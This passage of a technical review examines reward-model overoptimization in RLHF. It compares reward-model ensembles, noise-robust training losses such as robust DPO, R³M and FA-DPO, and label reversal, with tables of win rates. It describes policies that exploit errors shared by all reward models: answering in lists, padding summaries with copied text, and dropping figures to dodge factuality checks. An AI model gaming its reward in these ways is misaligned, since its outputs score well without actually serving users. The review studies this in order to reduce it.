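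The fine-tuning seed mattered more in larger models, even though no label flips were injected. Two models from the same pre-training run picked the same summary out of 64 in 59% of cases at 220 million parameters and in 43% at 3 billion. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues' best-of-n win rates were highest for their largest proxies.

### Best-of-n gains

The table gives percentage win rates against the starting policy, measured with the larger T5 reward model. The ensembles use mean scoring, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue.

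| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pre-training ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Fine-tuning ensembles gained 1.4 to 2.6 points, and pre-training ensembles gained 2.5 to 5.8. A percentage gain in score would be meaningless because the smallest single model's summaries had a negative average score (−0.24).

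Coste and colleagues compared their ensembles directly with single models, while the win rates here are against the starting policy, so the latter must be converted before the two can be compared. If differences in quality are normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of comparison, a rise from 85.3% to 87.3% against the starting policy corresponds to a direct win rate of about 54%. Across the six rows, fine-tuning ensembles would beat single models 52% to 54% of the time, and pre-training ensembles 53% to 59%. Coste and colleagues' mean-scoring ensembles, which are fine-tuning ensembles, won 54.9% of comparisons with clean labels and 57.8% with a quarter of the labels flipped.

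On this rough conversion, the gain with human labels looks closer to the gain with clean labels than to the gain with flipped ones. But the optimization was much lighter with human labels, which left less overoptimization for an ensemble to prevent. That may also be why mean scoring was usually the best rule or close to it with human labels, whereas it was the only rule that overoptimized in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n test with flipped labels.

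In PaLM-2-Large's evaluations, the ensembles were also better than single models on both tasks at 3 billion parameters. In these evaluations, pre-training ensembles had a significant advantage over fine-tuning ones on summaries but not on dialogue.

### Reinforcement learning gains

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learning policy at each of several KL penalty coefficients. These are the average scores for dialogue with the smallest reward models and mean scoring, again from the larger T5 model.

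| KL penalty coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pre-training ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Overoptimization clearly occurs with uncorrupted human labels. With a heavy penalty, the policy stays close to its starting point and the choice of reward model hardly matters. With the lightest penalty, the pre-training ensemble leads the single model by 1.57 points. When each method uses its own best penalty, the lead is 0.32 points, about a fifth as large. The smaller lead is the relevant one if a developer can tell when the policy has gone too far, and otherwise the larger one is.

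Larger reward models were more robust. At 3 billion parameters, the best dialogue score was 2.32 for single models, 2.56 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 2.65 for the pre-training ensemble. Neither ensemble's score had started to fall at the lightest penalty.

Those scores may be too favourable. Overoptimization was greater when measured with PaLM-2-Large than with the T5 evaluator, and the PaLM-2-Large win rates fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate those models' performance.

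### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the policies' outputs and found five changes that ensembles did not prevent. They tracked each change during training with 770-million-parameter reward models, comparing a pre-training ensemble with its individual members.

In dialogue, the policies began to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training, the share was roughly 50% for three of the five ensemble members and for the ensemble itself. Wrong labels probably didn't cause this, because the labels don't favor lists overall. It seems more likely that the reward models learned to give high scores to something that lists contain a lot of, such as separate suggestions, and that they all extrapolated in the same direction.

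Under the ensemble, summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and contained twice as much text copied from the post. Here the labels do contain a slight preference for longer summaries and more copying, which reinforcement learning greatly exaggerated.

In the news task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A short summary without figures contains few claims that a factuality model could mark as wrong, so every ensemble member could correctly give it a high score for factuality. Ensembles brought only small improvements on this task, and pre-training ensembles did about as well as fine-tuning ones. Adding members can't fix the problem because it lies in what the reward models were trained to measure.

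Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that an ensemble's disagreement reflects uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but is too low for text far from the training data. This is an argument for penalizing unfamiliar text, as BSPO and AdvPO do, because their penalties don't depend on reward models disagreeing.

### Why the labels can't explain the whole difference

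Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n, and in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion, but their setup differed in much more than the labels.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Gold reward model, with 0% or 25% flipped | People |
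| Judge | The same gold reward model | A larger reward model trained on the same labels, and PaLM-2-Large |
| Reward model sizes | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 220 million to 3 billion |
| End of reward model training | After five passes | At the checkpoint with the best validation result |
| Largest n | 12,500 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,000 steps, extended to 10,000 in some runs | 20,000 steps at each penalty |

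Choosing the best checkpoint probably made the measured gain smaller, because it limits how many wrong labels a reward model memorizes. The longer reinforcement learning runs work in the other direction, since they give a policy more time to find errors that all the members share.

The two studies also used different judges. If Coste and colleagues' gold model gave lists high scores, a policy that answered everything in lists would have scored well. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed the lists by looking at the text, and looking at the text from policies in a synthetic test might reveal similar patterns.

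The other fixes covered so far have weaker evidence of this kind. WARM's test on Anthropic's human labels measured only accuracy, and BSPO's "human" evaluation used GPT-4o as the judge.

### Losses built to resist wrong labels

Another group of methods changes the training loss so that wrong labels do less damage. Most of the language experiments use DPO, but the same corrections apply to reward model training.

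Robust DPO is the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, given earlier. It uses a single flip rate ε for every pair, and the developer has to supply it. To see what happens when the rate varies, let e be the true flip rate for one pair, L the loss on its correct label, and Δ the margin by which the better response outscores the worse one. Since reversing a label adds Δ to the Bradley-Terry loss, the average corrected loss is

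L + Δ (e − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The second term disappears only if e = ε, and an assumed rate that is right on average can still be wrong for nearly every pair. Suppose the developer assumes a 25% error rate and annotators never err on clear pairs. The extra term for those pairs is −0.5Δ, so training can always lower the loss by pushing the two scores further apart. On close pairs, where people err more than 25% of the time, the correction is too weak.

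R³M drops the single rate and assumes that only a few labels are wrong. In Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, each pair i gets its own correction δ_i, and the model assigns the recorded choice a probability of

σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) + δ_i).

A penalty λ|δ_i| keeps most corrections at exactly zero. The best value has a simple form,

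δ_i = max{log(1/λ − 1) − [r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)], 0}.

If the model scores the chosen response far enough above the rejected one, δ_i is zero and the pair has its usual influence on the scores. Otherwise δ_i makes up the shortfall, and the pair's influence stays at λ however much the scores contradict the label. Under the ordinary loss, that influence can approach 1. R³M therefore limits the influence of a suspicious label but doesn't reverse the label.

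The theoretical guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. The error bound contains a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of wrong labels among n, and this term doesn't shrink as n grows if the flip rate is fixed at 25%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover uniform flips at that rate, which most synthetic tests use.

FA-DPO, from Xu and colleagues, uses a logistic formula to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as response length. It then predicts the recorded label the same way as a method that assumes uniform flips, but uses each pair's own rate instead of a shared one. If the estimated rate is above 50%, the method can learn from the reversed label.

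SelectiveRM, the optimal transport method of Pan and colleagues, works with labels on single responses. It matches labelled responses with the model's predictions for similar responses, at a cost

C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j),

where z_i and z_j are numerical representations of two responses, r_i is a recorded label, r̂_j is a prediction, and ℓ is the loss between them. The method has to match only a fraction κ of the data, so it leaves out the labels that conflict most with those of similar responses. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the estimated noise rate. They acknowledge that the method may fail if wrong labels follow a systematic pattern that looks like a real preference, which is the case that matters most for length bias.

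*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later method from the same lead author, adds a small set of clean labels and lets the chance of an error vary with the response and the direction of the error. If both directions have the same fixed rate, its corrected loss reduces to the robust DPO formula, so CleanRM can be seen as that correction with a separate rate for each example.

They need clean labels because noisy labels generally aren't enough to identify these rates or to distinguish differences in taste from random flips. Expert audits or repeated annotation could provide them, although repeated annotation wouldn't remove a bias that most annotators share.

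### Do the tests favour the methods?

The table compares the noise each method assumes with the noise in its tests. The last column gives the change in win rate relative to ordinary DPO, in percentage points, in tests without added noise.

| Method | Assumed noise | Noise added in tests | Gain without added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Uniform flips at a known rate | Uniform flips, 40% in the film review test | −1.4 on UltraFeedback, −9.7 on HH_Golden |
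| R³M | A small number of wrong labels | Random flips, and three kinds of simulated human error | +4.3 on dialogue, +4.4 on summaries |
| FA-DPO | Flips that depend on features of the pair | Flips chosen by a similar formula, 10% to 40% | −0.2 on UltraFeedback, +1.7 on HH_Golden |
| SelectiveRM | Noise that varies with the response | Flips at fixed rates, 5% to 20% | Not reported |

Only the R³M row comes from ordinary human preferences. A language model labelled UltraFeedback. HH_Golden is a variant of Anthropic's data on which DPO ranks 98.9% of test pairs correctly, and people disagree too often for accuracy to be anywhere near that high on the original. The robust DPO figures come from Xu and colleagues, who were comparing robust DPO with their own method.

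FA-DPO has the clearest match between method and test. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a randomly initialized logistic model that uses the same kinds of features as FA-DPO. They made the task somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features in these tests. On HH_Golden, its lead over the best rival was 0.4 points with no labels flipped, 6 points with 10% flipped and nearly 30 points with 30% flipped. On UltraFeedback, the lead never exceeded 3.3 points.

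On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO reached 67.2% accuracy with 10% of labels flipped and 70.8% with 40% flipped. If 40% of labels were flipped uniformly at random, each label would keep at most 4% of its information, and some loss of accuracy would be hard to avoid. The flips in this experiment follow a rule, and a method that learns the rule can undo them, which may explain why FA-DPO does so well. Human errors would have to be about as predictable for the same gain to carry over.

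On UltraFeedback, Robust DPO's win rate in this test was below ordinary DPO's at every flip rate, though its accuracy was higher at three of the four. On HH_Golden, it beat ordinary DPO at every flip rate above zero. In Chowdhury and colleagues' film review test, where the flips were uniform as the method assumes, Robust DPO recovered most of the lost reward. So its benefit depends heavily on the noise, and perhaps also on how carefully each group tuned it.

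SelectiveRM's tests match its assumptions less closely, but they may still be easier than the problem it is meant to solve. Pan and colleagues argue that real noise varies with the response, but they flip labels at a fixed rate within each class. Independent flips are easy to correct for because most similar responses still have correct labels. If annotators make the same mistake on similar responses, those labels won't help correct it. With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063, but there is no matching comparison on the original human ratings.

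Bukharin and colleagues tested a wider range of errors in simulated robot control tasks with known rewards. In one test, they flipped the labels of the clearest pairs. When the share of flipped labels rose from about 6% to 25%, the ordinary method's return on one task fell from 94% to 9% of the return from training on the true reward. R³M's return fell from 90% to 21%, so the fix helped at the higher rate but did not prevent most of the loss. This drop supports the earlier calculation that errors on clear pairs do the most damage, which contradicts the result in *Aligning to Illusions*.

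The language experiments are more relevant to human labels. R³M raised the win rate against the starting policy from 59.9% to 64.1% with Anthropic's dialogue data and from 57.7% to 62.1% with Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons. Both datasets were unaltered. Claude 3 Sonnet judged responses to 800 prompts per task, so each difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points if the comparisons are independent. Neither gain is conclusive alone, but together they probably reflect a real improvement. On summaries, the share of losses also rose by about 2 points because there were fewer ties, which cuts the net gain roughly in half.

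It is less certain that R³M improved the policies by neutralizing wrong labels. On dialogue, adding dropout to ordinary DPO produced 2 points of the 4.3-point gain, although dropout lowered the win rate on summaries. R³M gave a nonzero correction to only 1.2% of dialogue pairs and 10.8% of summary pairs. Those shares depend on λ, so they aren't estimates of the error rate, but 1.2% is far below the share of labels in the dialogue dataset, about a quarter, in which Wang and colleagues found signs of problems. Claude 3 did agree less often with the labels that received a correction, so at least some of them were probably wrong.

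When Bukharin and colleagues flipped extra labels at random, R³M stayed ahead of DPO on both tasks, and its lead on summaries grew. A test with added flips would therefore have overstated R³M's gain on the original summary labels.

### Reversing the labels that a reward model disputes

If many human labels are wrong, correcting them should produce better policies. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that developed FA-DPO, tried this in *RLTHF* while preparing data for another experiment. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, found the pairs in which it still scored the rejected response higher, and reversed those labels. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit summary data.

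They then trained policies with DPO on the original and the reversed labels. Using the reversed labels raised the win rate against the starting policy from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of roughly 1.1 points. The 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is therefore too large to be chance, but the 0.8-point gain on summaries could easily be.

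Xu and colleagues conclude that reversing the labels corrected more errors than it introduced. If so, more than half of the reversed labels were wrong, and the original error rate in HH-RLHF was above 12.5%. This fits Wang and colleagues' evidence that reversing the most disputed labels in the same dataset made them useful for training.

The 25% figure, though, is the share of training pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the label, not the share of labels that are wrong. A model can also disagree with a label because it has failed to learn something. The largest reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment disagreed with 28.5% of held-out helpfulness labels, which doesn't show that all of those labels were wrong.

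Reversing labels may also raise the win rate without making the labels more correct. Every label then matches one reward model's ranking, so the policy learns from a much more consistent set of preferences. The reward model started from a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions, and its rankings may be closer to Claude's than the annotators' are. Xu and colleagues report no human check of the reversed pairs.

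The rest of the experiment gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It used the reversed labels as the truth, in place of human annotators. RLTHF starts with labels from GPT-4o, corrects the ones most likely to be wrong, and trains a reward model to relabel the whole dataset. Policies trained on its labels won 58.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on summaries, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% for policies trained on the reversed labels themselves. If the win rate measured only how correct the labels were, an imperfect copy of the true labels should not have done better than the originals. Either the reversed labels still contained many errors, or Claude rewards something other than agreement with people, such as the consistency of a model's labels.

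Reversal also treats every kind of disagreement as an error. When an annotator sensibly prefers a short answer and the reward model scores long ones higher, reversal replaces a good label with the model's bias. An ensemble trained on the resulting labels would have fewer random errors to average out, and its members would agree even more closely in scoring long answers higher.
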